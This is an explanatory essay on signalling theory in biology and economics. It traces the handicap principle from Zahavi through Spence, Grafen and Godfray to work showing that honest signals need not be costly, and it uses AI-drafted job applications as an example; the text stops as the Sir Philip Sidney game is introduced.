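# Must honest communication be costly to be trusted? The handicap principle, cheap honest signals and the cost of lying

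## Why believe a signal whose sender could gain by lying?

Signalling theory is the study of how one party can learn from another something it cannot check directly. Economists and evolutionary biologists have worked on it since the 1970s. The economists wanted to know how an employer can pick out able workers before seeing them work. The biologists wanted to know why a peahen responds to a peacock's train, or a parent bird to a chick's begging. These cases are hard because the party with the information could often gain by misrepresenting it. The best-known answer from biology is the handicap principle, Amotz Zahavi's claim that signals must be costly to be honest.

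A job applicant (the sender) knows roughly how good they are at the work, and the employer (the receiver) does not. The applicant's ability is the sender's type, meaning whatever the sender knows about itself or the world that the receiver wants to know. Biologists often call this quality. The application letter is a signal, an act or trait that serves to influence a receiver by conveying information. An act can be informative without being a signal. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, mentions a mouse that rustles in the grass within earshot of an owl. The owl learns something, but biologists usually do not class the rustle as a signal, because it only harms the mouse.

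The employer wants to hire only able applicants, but every applicant wants the job, so less able applicants would like to pass for able ones. This is a conflict of interest because some senders want a response that the receiver would not give if it knew their type. The conflict is only partial, since the employer and the able applicants both want the able applicants to be hired.

Suppose that at first only able applicants write letters that deal closely with the advertised job, and employers learn to hire people who write them. Less able applicants can then win jobs by writing such letters too. As more of them do so, employers learn less from the letters and give them less weight, until nobody has a reason to write one. As Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) write in *Communication and Common Interest*, "If no one is listening, there is no point in talking." Hurd describes the same collapse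 among animals. If every fighting animal signalled enormous strength and every chick signalled starvation, receivers would presumably evolve to ignore them. Animals don't have to calculate what they will gain, as a job applicant does, because natural selection favours signals that increase survival or reproduction, which is what "gain" means in biology.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely written applications fitted the job post on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where people bid for short jobs such as building a website. Before language models such as ChatGPT came into wide use, an application one standard deviation more tailored than another improved the worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a sample where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort, and effort predicted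 whether the worker would complete the job. Once language models could write the applications, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site before and after 19 April 2023, when the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that drafts a tailored letter. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (an employer getting in touch with a bidder) fell by 52%. It fell for letters written with and without the button, as one would expect if employers could not tell them apart.

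It is less certain how much damage this does. Galdin and Silbert simulated the extreme case, a market with no written signal, and found that employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues studied the actual rollout and found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, though they had only a few months of data.

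### Two types, two signals and a prize

Easy imitation can ruin a signal. The smallest model that shows how costly imitation must be to prevent this has two types of sender, high and low, and two signals, strong and weak. A prize is worth *V* to either type. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, and wants to give the prize only to the high type. The cost of a signal may depend on the sender's type, so let c(H, strong) be the high type's cost of sending the strong signal and c(L, strong) the low type's, with c(H, weak) and c(L, weak) defined likewise for the weak signal.

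An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for the sender and one for the receiver, such that neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. In the candidate equilibrium, high types send the strong signal, low types send the weak one, and the receiver gives the prize only in return for the strong signal. The receiver has no reason to change, since it already rewards every high type and no low type. The strategies are therefore an equilibrium if neither type of sender would gain by switching signals.

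A high type ends up with *V* − c(H, strong) if it sends the strong signal and with −c(H, weak) if it sends the weak one. It keeps to the strong signal if

c(H, strong) − c(H, weak) < *V*.

A low type that keeps to the weak signal ends up with −c(L, weak). By copying the strong signal it would win the prize and end up with *V* − c(L, strong). It leaves the strong signal alone if

c(L, strong) − c(L, weak) > *V*.

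So the extra cost of the strong signal must be below *V* for the high type and above *V* for the low type. Economists call the extra cost of making a signal slightly stronger a marginal cost. When both inequalities hold, the two types send different signals and the receiver can infer the sender's type. This is an honest equilibrium, which economists also call a separating equilibrium. The inequalities depend on the difference between the costs of the two signals, not on the total cost to an honest sender.

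The condition can fail in two ways. If the extra cost is above *V* for both types, neither sends the strong signal, even though it would win the prize. If the extra cost is below *V* for both, low types copy high types, and a receiver that rewards every strong signal rewards everyone. In either case, both types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. When this situation is stable, it is called a pooling equilibrium.

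Pooling can be stable even where honest signalling would also be stable. If receivers ignore all signals, no sender gains by sending the strong, more costly one, and if nobody sends the strong one, receivers lose nothing by ignoring signals. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) find pooling equilibria in a similar game between a parent and a child who is either needy or healthy, whatever the costs and benefits. The honesty condition therefore explains why honest signalling lasts once it exists, but not how it starts.

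Communication can also persist when signals are only partly honest. When begging is costly, but not enough to deter a healthy child, Kane and Zollman's game can settle into a state where some healthy children beg and parents answer only some of the begging. Hurd compares a mix of honest and dishonest signals to a city in which 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit and everyone treats a $20 bill as worth $19. People still accept the bills because they have already allowed for the fakes. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) go further in *A general signalling theory*, arguing that a signal can persist without being honest even on average. The collapse of the application letter is the worst case, since a signal can survive many liars.

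### What honest senders pay and what faking would cost

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) had students in Budapest play this kind of game for a prize of 1,200 Hungarian forints. The table illustrates the honesty condition with two of their set-ups. It gives the costs and what each sender would end up with if the receiver rewarded only the strong signal. A negative cost is a payment to the sender.

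| Set-up | Sender | Cost of weak signal | Cost of strong signal | Extra cost of strong signal | Result of sending weak | Result of sending strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest high type pays | High | −100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 1,100 |
| | Low | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | −300 |
| Honest high type pays nothing | High | −200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 1,200 |
| | Low | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | −300 |

In both set-ups the high type does best with the strong signal and the low type with the weak one, because the 1,200 to be won is more than the high type's 200 but less than the low type's 1,500. The equilibrium cost is what it actually costs an honest sender to send its signal. For the high type this is 100 in the first set-up and zero in the second. The cost of faking is what sending another type's signal would cost a sender, beyond the cost of its honest signal. For the low type this is 1,500 in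 both set-ups. Faking would leave the low type 300 worse off, so it does not try, and nobody incurs the 1,500 as long as everyone is honest.

Charging the high type 100 does not deter the low type from sending the strong signal, because the low type's own costs stay the same. Számadó and colleagues also included a set-up in which the high type receives 100 for sending the strong signal. The honesty condition still holds there, because the strong signal again costs the high type 200 more than the weak one and the low type 1,500 more. In another set-up, the high type pays 100 and the low type pays nothing, whichever signal they send. Although the high type now pays to send the strong signal, the low type can copy it at no extra cost, so the receiver has no reason to trust it.

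An everyday example from the same paper is a child who tells their parents about a good grade. Telling them costs the child nothing and may even be a pleasure. The parents can still believe it if a child with a bad grade would have more to lose by making the same claim, for instance because the school report will arrive soon.

The distinction also applies to signals that vary by degree, such as the time a chick spends begging. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues explain in *Honest signalling made simple* that the potential cost of deception deters cheating here too. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) show mathematically that the equilibrium cost in games with such signals can take any value, even a negative one, without affecting whether honesty is stable.

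All of this assumes that the low type wants the prize. An applicant who would be miserable in a job they could not do, and would rather not get it, has no reason to pass for able even if the strong signal is free. When interests are shared in this way, honesty needs no special cost to protect it. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez make the general point that when sender and receiver rank the possible outcomes in the same order, both can get their best result if the sender reports truthfully and the receiver acts on the report, and neither then has an incentive to change. Even cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and do not themselves change anyone's payoff, can then be informative.

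### Three questions about cost

The claim that honest signals must be costly can conflate three separate questions. The one closest to Zahavi's wording is whether honest senders must bear a cost. In the two-type model they may, but they don't have to. An able freelancer who spent an evening on a letter did bear one.

Where every sender wants the prize and the low type can send the strong signal, full honesty requires that faking cost more than the prize is worth. This cost can take many forms. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, attaches it to the lie itself. For every sender, the truth is the least costly message, and the cost of a lie rises at an increasing rate as the lie moves further from the truth.

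In the model, the receiver cannot observe what a signal costs the sender, and does not need to. It sees a strong or a weak signal and responds in a way that suits the costs senders face. But those costs can change without the receiver noticing. Employers on Freelancer.com read the letters but did not see the effort behind them. Galdin and Silbert estimated that effort from records of workers' clicks. Tailoring had been worth reading because it went with more effort, but among applications written with the site's own AI tool, they found that more effort went with less tailoring. Employers had no such records and no way to know who had used the tool. According to Cui and colleagues, employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the site and are harder to fake. The correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%, a shift that may favour established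 workers over able newcomers with no record.

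## Why did biologists come to think that honest signals must be wasteful?

Zahavi began with the peacock's train. Charles Darwin had explained such ornaments by female choice. A train may shorten a male's life, but it can still spread if females prefer males who have one. He did not explain why females would have this preference. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested that the preference might begin because ornamented males tended to be of good quality. It could then reinforce itself, because females who choose ornamented males have ornamented sons, whom other females choose in turn. The ornament can keep growing over generations even after it has stopped indicating quality.

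In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) doubted this. A female can judge a male by his voice, colour, movements and shape. If one ornament stopped reflecting quality, females who relied on it would get worse mates than females who relied on the other traits. So ornaments must stay connected to quality in some way, and Zahavi thought they did so through the harm they do to the males that carry them.

### A test that the male has survived

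A bright train makes a peacock easier for predators to see, and a long one makes it harder for him to escape. (Zahavi took this for granted, and researchers measured it only much later.) A male who survives with a large train has therefore passed a test, and a larger train makes the test harder. Zahavi called such an ornament a handicap.

Suppose that 100 good and 100 poor young males all grow long trains, and that predators kill 20 of the good males and 80 of the poor ones because of their trains. Of the 100 survivors, 80 are good. A female who picks any survivor has an 80% chance of getting a good mate, compared with 50% if she had picked at random among the young males. The males don't adjust their trains to their quality, so most survivors are good only because predators killed more of the poor males.

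Zahavi accepted that both sexes lose something through the handicap. A male with equally good genes and no train would be fitter, and a female would do better to mate with him if she could recognise his quality. Since she can't, she settles for a handicapped male whose quality she can be sure of. Zahavi also expected the form of a signal to suit its message, because a handicap is useful to a female only if it tests something that matters to her.

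One of Zahavi's examples was the kittiwake, a gull that nests on cliffs where few predators can reach it. Kittiwakes fight fiercely for places in the middle of the colony while well-protected sites elsewhere stay empty, and the birds in the middle breed more successfully. He suggested that the fighting had become a test of quality, and a relevant one because colonial birds also have to fight each other for food. He offered such cases only as possibilities and said that other hypotheses could explain them too.

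### From costly to wasteful

The 1975 paper already contained the idea that efficiency would spoil a sexual display. A warbler that only needed to announce where it was could do so with little effort and from cover, but its song would then not reveal how much risk it could take and still survive.

Zahavi later made waste central to the theory. In their 1997 book *The Handicap Principle*, Amotz and Avishag Zahavi wrote that "by wasting one proves conclusively that one has enough assets to waste and more" (quoted by Számadó and colleagues in *A general signalling theory*). The economist Thorstein Veblen had similarly argued in 1899 that useless luxuries are good evidence of wealth because only the wealthy can afford to squander money on them.

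Zahavi later made a stronger claim than the one about surviving a test. He argued that signals carry extra costs whose function is to make them reliable. Without that claim, a peacock's train might be dangerous simply because no safer ornament would attract females. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea, describe how he came to set signals apart from all other traits. Natural selection makes a wing or a leg efficient, but he held that signals evolve by a separate process of "signal selection" that favours waste. As Penn and Számadó complain, he never explained how this process would work.

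Zahavi first used the handicap principle to explain ornaments and mate choice, though even in 1975 he thought it might solve many other puzzles. He later applied it to threats between rivals, signals between species, human language and art, and even communication between the cells of a single body.

### Fifteen years of doubt

John Maynard Smith objected in 1976 that a choosy female's sons inherit their father's handicap along with his quality. It was not obvious that the good genes would make up for the handicap, and he thought verbal argument could not settle the question. Richard Dawkins objected that if costly traits evolved because of their costs rather than in spite of them, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye.

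Early mathematical models counted against Zahavi's idea. According to Penn and Számadó, choosy females in the first model soon lost any advantage they had gained. The handicap also failed in Maynard Smith's later model, in which daughters inherit their father's quality without his ornament, and a third model gave it no more support. It was also hard to distinguish Zahavi's process from Fisher's in these models, because once females prefer an ornament for any reason, Fisher's self-reinforcing process can take over.

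Zahavi (1977), in *The Cost of Honesty*, replied that his critics had overlooked the fact that young or weak deer often grow smaller antlers, or none. If each male grows only as large a handicap as he can bear, and a handicap of a given size burdens a good male less than a poor one, honest advertising may cost very little. This mechanism differs from the survival test in the 1975 version, where poor males grow a large ornament and die. Here the ornament indicates quality because poor males do not grow a large one.

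The reply did not end the doubts. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage, 2022) cites a 1986 paper by Mark Kirkpatrick as an example. Kirkpatrick analysed several genetic models, including some in which the ornament depended on the male's condition, and concluded that the handicap mechanism does not work. Andrew Pomiankowski answered that it sometimes works, but Penn and Számadó report that in his own model the ornament could spread only if enough females already preferred it.

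Biologists had good reason to be cautious, because Zahavi's verbal argument could mean several things and most attempts to turn it into mathematics had failed. *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) explained why models of the survival test had failed. In those models, a male either carries the ornament or does not, whatever his quality. A signalling model needs males that can adjust their signal to what they know about their own quality.

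### Schooling as a signal

Economists had such a model before Zahavi published anything on handicaps. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. Some workers produce 1 and the others produce 2. A worker can get any amount of schooling, *y*, which in this example doesn't raise productivity. Schooling costs a less productive worker *y*, counting time and effort as well as money, but costs a more productive worker only *y*/2.

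Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least *y\** of schooling produce 2 and that all others produce 1, and pays them accordingly. Workers will then choose either no schooling or exactly *y\**, because any other amount would mean more schooling for no more pay.

A less able worker earns 1 without schooling and would net 2 − *y\** with it, so this worker stays out of school if *y\** is above 1. An abler worker would earn 1 without schooling and nets 2 − *y\**/2 with it, so this worker goes to school if *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms its belief.

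This is the honesty condition from the two-type model. The prize is a wage higher by 1, and the extra cost of the strong signal is *y\** for one group and *y\**/2 for the other. Spence called it a critical assumption that signalling costs fall as productivity rises.

This model also produces waste, but as a result rather than as an explanation. With a threshold of 1.2 and equal numbers of each type, abler workers end up with 1.4 and less able workers with 1. If no one could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average product, 1.5, and both groups would be better off. No single worker can bring this about by skipping school, because the employer would assume that worker was less able.

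According to Penn and Számadó, no biology journal had cited Spence's paper before Grafen brought the economists' models to biologists' attention. They consider Spence's model and Grafen's nearly identical. Grafen, however, thought the two fields had little to learn from each other, because in the economic model he thought closest to his own, a later one by John Riley, the buyer pays the seller a price that depends on the signal, whereas a female does not pay a male.

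### Grafen's model, step by step

Spence's example has two types of worker. In Grafen's model quality varies continuously, so each male could try to pass for one only slightly better than himself. A male cannot change his quality, *q*, but he can choose how strong a signal, *s*, to send. The female sees *s* but not *q*, and chooses a response, *r*, which one can think of as her willingness to mate with him. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, use a version in which *q* runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and a male's fitness is

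*w* = *r*^0.3 × *q*^*s*.

The first factor is his success with females, which rises with their response. The second is his survival. A male who sends no signal has a survival of 1, since any number to the power of 0 is 1. One unit of signal would reduce survival to 0.8 for a male of quality 0.8 and to 0.2 for a male of quality 0.2. The female does best if her response matches the male's true quality (*r* = *q*).

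The steps are easier to follow with the logarithm of fitness, which is highest at the same signal as fitness itself:

ln *w* = 0.3 ln *r* + *s* ln *q*.

On this scale, each additional unit of signal costs a male −ln *q*, which is 0.22 for a male of quality 0.8, 0.69 for one of 0.5 and 1.61 for one of 0.2. The marginal cost of signalling is therefore higher for lower-quality males, as Spence's assumption requires. A given improvement in the female's response is worth the same to all of them.

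Now let *R*(*s*) be the female's rule for responding to a signal of strength *s*. A male has found his best signal when a slight increase would gain him as much as it costs him:

0.3 *R*′(*s*)/*R*(*s*) = −ln *q*.

In an honest equilibrium the female infers each male's quality correctly, so *R*(*s*) equals the *q* of the male who sends *s*. Putting *R*(*s*) in place of *q* gives an equation for the rule alone:

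0.3 *R*′(*s*)/*R*(*s*) = −ln *R*(*s*).

To solve it one needs a starting point. The worst male sends no signal, because females will recognise him as the worst anyway and a signal would only cost him survival. Hence *R*(0) = 0.2, and the solution is

ln *R*(*s*) = ln 0.2 × e^(−*s*/0.3).

Setting *R*(*s*) equal to *q* and solving for *s* gives the signal that each male sends:

*s*(*q*) = 0.3 ln(ln 0.2 / ln *q*).

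No male can do better by departing from this. Given the female's rule, as a male signals more, the logarithm of his fitness changes at the rate ln *q* − ln *R*(*s*). This rate is positive while females underrate him, zero when they rate him correctly, and negative when they overrate him, so his fitness is highest when they rate him correctly.

| Quality | Signal | Survival | Fitness if honest | Fitness if he copies the signal of a male of 0.8 |
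|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The male of quality 0.8 signals at about 0.59, giving up about 12% of his survival in return for a better response. If he signalled like a male of quality 0.5, he would live longer but end up with 0.77 instead of 0.82. A male of quality 0.5 who copied him would get the same response but give up 34% of his survival, and would end up with about 0.62 instead of about 0.68.

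The male of quality 0.5 gives up more survival by being honest (16%) than the male of quality 0.8 does, although his signal is less than half as strong. Grafen found the same pattern in his example, where males of middling quality survived worst. He warned biologists not to expect males with larger ornaments to do worse. Better males send stronger signals but can bear them more easily, so in a population at equilibrium the strongest signallers have the highest fitness overall.

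How much survival an honest male gives up depends on how strongly females respond to differences between males. In Grafen's example the exponent on *r* is 3 or 4, compared with 0.3 for Lachmann and colleagues. An exponent of 3 corresponds roughly to a female who picks the best of four males. In Grafen's example, a male who gives the weakest possible signal has a chance of survival equal to his quality. The best male, whose quality is 0.8, would therefore have a 0.8 chance of survival with the weakest signal, but by Grafen's formula signalling honestly lowers it to about 0.21.

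How strongly a male has to signal also depends on the quality of the worst male. Each male has to signal strongly enough to make copying him unprofitable for the males just below him, who in turn have to deter the males below them. If the worst male in the smaller example had a quality of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the male with a quality of 0.8 would have to signal at 0.86 instead of 0.59.

### What Grafen concluded

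The example is a special case of a result by Grafen, who proved that an honest equilibrium exists whenever signalling is costly, males gain from a higher rating, and the cost of a little more signal, relative to the value of a higher rating, is lower for better males. He also argued the converse. If better males signal more at equilibrium and every male would gain from a higher rating, then females must be reading the signal correctly, since otherwise they would do better with another rule. Signalling more must cost something, or every male would do it. And because the better male stops at a higher level, the relative cost of more signal must be lower for him.

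Grafen called this the main handicap result and thought it vindicated Zahavi. "The evolutionary stability of persuasive signalling necessitates honesty, which necessitates waste", he wrote. The example shows one sense in which the cost is a waste, since the male lowers his chance of survival only to be believed. If females could see quality directly, the male of quality 0.8 would get the same response without signalling, and his fitness would be 0.94 instead of 0.82. The mathematics may not support Grafen's more general statement, and Penn and Számadó later accused him of misreading his own model.

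He limited his claim to persuasive signals, meaning signals from senders who want the receiver to overrate them. He expected signals to be clear and cheap where both sides want the receiver to get it right, as when worker bees with the same two parents tell each other where food is. He also allowed for a minority of cheats for whom the signal happens to be unusually cheap. He did not claim to have explained any particular animal. The model could apply to red deer that roar or to antelopes that leap high while a lion chases them, but only field evidence could show whether it did.

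### Chicks that need the food more

In 1991 the biologist Charles Godfray published a model of begging in which a given signal costs every sender the same, but senders differ in how much they stand to gain. If the main danger of begging is that the noise attracts predators, a loud call may be as risky for a well-fed chick as for a hungry one, though the hungry chick has more use for the food.

In the version that Lachmann and colleagues analyse, a chick's condition, *q*, runs from 0.5 (very hungry) to 2.5 (well fed). An amount of food, *r*, brings the chick a benefit of 1 − e^(−*rq*) and costs the parent 0.08*r* in future offspring. The parent does best to go on feeding until another unit of food would bring the chick a benefit of only 0.08. This happens at

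*r* = (1/*q*) ln(*q*/0.08),

which is 3.67 units for the hungriest chick and 1.38 for the best-fed one.

The chick also has a genetic stake in its parent's future offspring, but counts their loss at only half the parent's rate, 0.04 per unit of food. If begging did chicks no harm, the hungriest would want 5.05 units and the best-fed 1.65. Both amounts are more than the parent would choose to give, so both chicks have a reason to exaggerate.

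Now suppose that any chick loses 0.04 for each extra unit of food it begs for. It already counts a loss of 0.04 per unit for its siblings, so its total loss per unit is 0.08, the same as the parent's. Each chick then begs for exactly the amount that the parent wants to give it. The hungriest chick loses about 0.09 by begging, and the best-fed one loses nothing because it gets its 1.38 units without begging. If the best-fed chick begged as hard as the hungriest, it would also lose about 0.09, but the extra food would bring it a benefit of only about 0.03.

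Vigorous begging can indicate either a needy chick or a strong one, depending on the assumptions. In Godfray's model it indicates need. Grafen had also mentioned nestlings, but he assumed that parents want to feed the chicks that are growing best and that small chicks suffer more from the effort of begging, so vigorous begging would indicate strength.

Godfray's model seemed to strengthen the case for waste, because begging still costs honest chicks something even though it costs them no less than it costs liars. In both models, however, the cost to honest senders depends on an assumption about how costs vary with the signal and the sender. Lachmann and colleagues later rebuilt both models so that the cost to honest senders was close to zero.

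### How the sceptics came round

Before Grafen's work appeared in print, Dawkins read the manuscripts and retracted his scepticism about the handicap principle in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. He wrote that if Grafen was right, biologists could no longer use common sense to rule out theories of "almost limitless craziness". Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi at a Royal Society meeting. Penn and Számadó think that endorsements from such eminent people did much to make the principle respectable, and point out that opinion changed without decisive new evidence from animals.

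Critics had objected that the handicap could not work, and Grafen described conditions under which it could. But he did not show that costs keep any actual signal honest, let alone that they do so in all communication, as Zahavi claimed. Hurd notes that Grafen's model won the handicap hypothesis wide support, but that researchers in the other fields to which Zahavi extended the hypothesis mostly did not follow him.

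## Can honesty be free if lying is expensive?

Grafen concluded that honest signals of quality have to be wasteful. Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, tested this in the simplest possible signalling game, with two types of sender, two signals and two responses. For signalling to be honest, the extra cost of the strong signal must be below the value of the receiver's response, *V*, for high-quality senders and above *V* for low-quality senders.

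Grafen had derived three main results: different types send different signals, signals are costly, and they cost worse senders more. Hurd asked which of them must hold in this game. The first holds by definition, because honest signalling here means that different types send different signals. The third follows from the honesty condition, which requires the strong signal to cost low types more than *V* and high types less than *V*. The second need not hold, because the high type's extra cost can be zero or negative as long as imitation would cost low types more than *V*.

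Hurd's example is a bird that catches insects in flight. Suppose long tail feathers help it fly, good males can grow them at almost no cost, and poor males do better to spend those resources on their immune systems. Females can then rely on a long tail as a sign of a good male, although it would benefit him even if no female responded. Hurd admitted that biologists might not call such a tail a signal, since it could have evolved for flight rather than communication. That objection doesn't apply to a trait that evolved to communicate and costs nothing.

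Szabolcs Számadó reached a similar conclusion in 1999, and Lachmann and colleagues credit both researchers with showing that honest signals can be arbitrarily cheap in games of this kind. In *An exploration of signalling behaviour by both analytic and simulation means*, Bullock found honest equilibria without handicaps even when the prize's value varied with the sender's quality.

Hurd doubted that free honest signals would exist where quality and signals vary continuously. With only two types of sender, the honest sender's and the liar's costs are separate, but with continuous variation there is always someone only slightly worse than the honest sender, whose costs would probably be only slightly higher. In Grafen's model, each male's signal has to be costly enough to deter the males just below him in quality.

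### Honesty fixes the slope, not the total

Lachmann and colleagues showed in 2001 that continuous variation does not make honesty costly. They began with a deliberately unrealistic cost function. If *q* is a sender's true quality and *p* the quality it claims, the cost is

*D*(*q*, *p*) = 0 if *p* ≤ *q*, and infinite if *p* > *q*.

Suppose senders can claim any quality up to their true one at no cost, but die if they exaggerate at all. Since they gain from a higher rating, they all claim exactly their true quality, and none of them incurs a cost.

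Costs in nature are unlikely to jump like this, so the authors also considered smooth cost functions. Let *H*(*q*, *p*) be the benefit to a sender of quality *q* when the receiver treats it as having quality *p*. Honesty is an equilibrium if *H* − *D* is highest at *p* = *q*. At that point a slightly higher claim must cost as much as it gains:

∂*D*/∂*p* = ∂*H*/∂*p* at *p* = *q*.

This fixes the marginal cost at the honest signal. The total cost of that signal is the sum of the marginal costs of all the steps up to it, starting from the claim *q*₀ that costs nothing:

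*D*(*q*, *q*) = ∫ (∂*D*/∂*p*) d*p*, from *p* = *q*₀ to *p* = *q*.

Almost all of those steps are claims this sender never makes. They can cost almost nothing, as long as the marginal cost rises to the required level just before the honest signal.

For example, suppose that receivers rate senders from 0 to 100 and that each point is worth 1 unit of fitness. A sender whose true quality is 60 can make claims for free up to some point below 60. From there the marginal cost rises steadily, reaching 1 at 60. Claiming another point is worth more than it costs only below 60, so the sender does best to claim 60. The table shows what happens when the costs begin closer to the sender's true quality.

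| Claim at which costs begin | Cost of claiming 60 (honest) | Extra cost of claiming 70 | Net loss from claiming 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 11 | 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 59 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 |

The marginal cost at 60 is 1 in every row, but the honest sender's cost is 25 in one row and 0.5 in another. Honest signalling costs least in the row where lying costs most.

Lachmann and colleagues note that the curvature of the cost function, meaning how quickly its slope changes, sets a lower limit on the cost of honesty. If the marginal cost rises by *K* with each point, it takes 1/*K* points to go from 0 to 1. The marginal cost averages half a unit per point over that range, so the total cost is 1/(2*K*). This total can be as small as one likes, but only if the marginal cost rises steeply enough.

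### Rebuilding Grafen's and Godfray's models

In the version of Grafen's model that Lachmann and colleagues analysed, a signal of strength *s* multiplies a male's survival by *q*^*s*. They called this a "strong and arbitrary constraint". Each unit of signal reduces a given male's survival by the same proportion, including the units below his honest signal.

They replaced this with a marginal cost that depends on how the response a male seeks compares with the one his true quality deserves. The marginal cost is close to zero well below the deserved response, equals the marginal benefit at that response, and approaches twice the marginal benefit well above it. By making this rise steep enough, they kept the equilibrium cost below 0.01 on the logarithmic scale, or less than 1% of survival. With Grafen's cost function, the male of quality 0.8 lost 12%.

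An honest male of quality 0.5 then has a fitness of at least 0.80, up from 0.68, and one of quality 0.8 has at least 0.92, up from 0.82. If the lower-quality male copied the better one, his fitness would be only about 0.65. Females learn just as much as in the original model, and nearly all the waste is gone.

In Godfray's model, begging costs a chick 0.04 for each extra unit of food, whatever its condition. Lachmann and colleagues let the cost depend on both condition and the amount of food. Each chick can beg at almost no cost until it approaches the amount its parent would want to give. The marginal cost is 0.04 at that amount and nearly 0.08 well beyond it. The caption to their graph gives an equilibrium cost below 0.001, while the appendix gives 0.0001. Even 0.001 is only about a ninetieth of the hungriest chick's cost in Godfray's model.

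These examples prove that honesty does not require waste, but not that any animal can avoid it. For an honest signal to be low-cost, its cost must start to rise sharply at a different point for each type of sender. Lachmann and colleagues accepted that where the main cost of begging is the risk from predators, every chick may face the same cost, as Godfray assumed, and honest begging would then be costly. They also expected ornaments such as the peacock's train to have some equilibrium cost, because an animal's physiology limits how the cost can vary with the signal.

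### When receivers make mistakes

Punishment by receivers is a more promising source of steep costs. Male sparrows have black bibs that may indicate fighting ability. A larger bib takes little to grow, but other sparrows may attack a bird whose bib exaggerates its strength, and this cost can begin with the slightest exaggeration.

A sender's losses depend on the signal the receiver thinks it saw, so an honest sender can be punished by mistake. Suppose again that each point of apparent quality is worth 1 unit, and that other birds inflict a loss of 2 units for each point by which a bib seems to overstate its owner's true quality. If they read bibs perfectly, honest birds lose nothing.

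Now suppose their readings are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. An honest bird will seem to exaggerate half the time, by about 8 points on average. It then loses 16 units, so its average loss over all encounters is 8. Honesty is still its best policy, because one more point of bib would gain it 1 unit but add 2 units of punishment in slightly more than half of all encounters. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the average loss falls to 0.8.

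Misreading smooths out the sharp bend in the cost curve that made honest signals cheap, so honest senders bear a cost again. Lachmann and colleagues expected natural selection to favour clear, precise signals where receivers punish exaggeration, because such signals reduce costly mistakes.

### Honest signals that benefit the sender

Lachmann and colleagues did not allow costs below zero. Számadó and colleagues removed this restriction in their 2023 proof. They add a trade-off function *T* to the benefit *B* that a sender gets from an amount *z* of some resource, such as food. *T* covers everything else that asking for this amount does to the sender's fitness. If *ẑ* is the amount that the receiver would want to give a sender of quality *q*, honesty requires that

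*T* = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

Here *D*(*q*) is the effect of the honest signal itself, and a negative value means a cost. The next term offsets what the sender would gain by getting slightly more than *ẑ*. The squared term, with *ε* above zero, makes *ẑ* the sender's best choice rather than its worst, at least among nearby amounts. Since *D*(*q*) appears only as a separate term, changing it doesn't affect honesty. In one of the paper's examples, it goes up and down like a wave as quality rises.

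In models such as Grafen's, survival multiplies mating success, so the terms are not independent. The authors still found honest equilibria in these models in which signals are free or beneficial. They attribute the earlier finding that honest signals are costly to two additional assumptions: that stronger signals always cost more, and that the worst sender sends no signal and incurs no cost. Under these assumptions, every better sender has a positive cost.

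In Godfray's model of chicks begging for food, the cost of begging is proportional to what the parent loses by feeding the chick. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, showed that a cost proportional to the chick's own gain from the food also produces honesty. Any combination of the two whose weights add up to 1 does too, even if one weight is negative.

With the numbers Lachmann and colleagues used, the hungriest chick loses about 0.09 by begging under Godfray's rule, and 0.17 if the loss is proportional to its own gain. With weights of 3 and −2, begging benefits it by about 0.07, not counting the food. The best-fed chick would lose about 0.24 by begging as hard, and the extra food would be worth only 0.03 to it.

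In *Honesty needs no cost*, Számadó goes further and makes every signal beneficial to every sender. Suppose the strong signal gives a low type 1 unit and the weak signal gives it 5, while a high type gets 5 from the strong signal and 4 from the weak one. The receiver's response to the strong signal adds 3. A low type that fakes the strong signal ends up with 4 instead of 5, so it stays honest, while a high type gains by sending the strong signal. A liar loses nothing in absolute terms, but it gives up 4 units of benefit to get a response worth 3. Faking is still costly in that sense, and it has to be, or low types would send the strong signal too.

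### Begging from a relative

Maynard Smith devised the Sir Philip Sidney game in 1991 to show how costs could keep communication between relatives honest. The game is named after a sixteenth-century English statesman who, lying wounded on a battlefield, is said to have given his water to another soldier because the other man needed it more.

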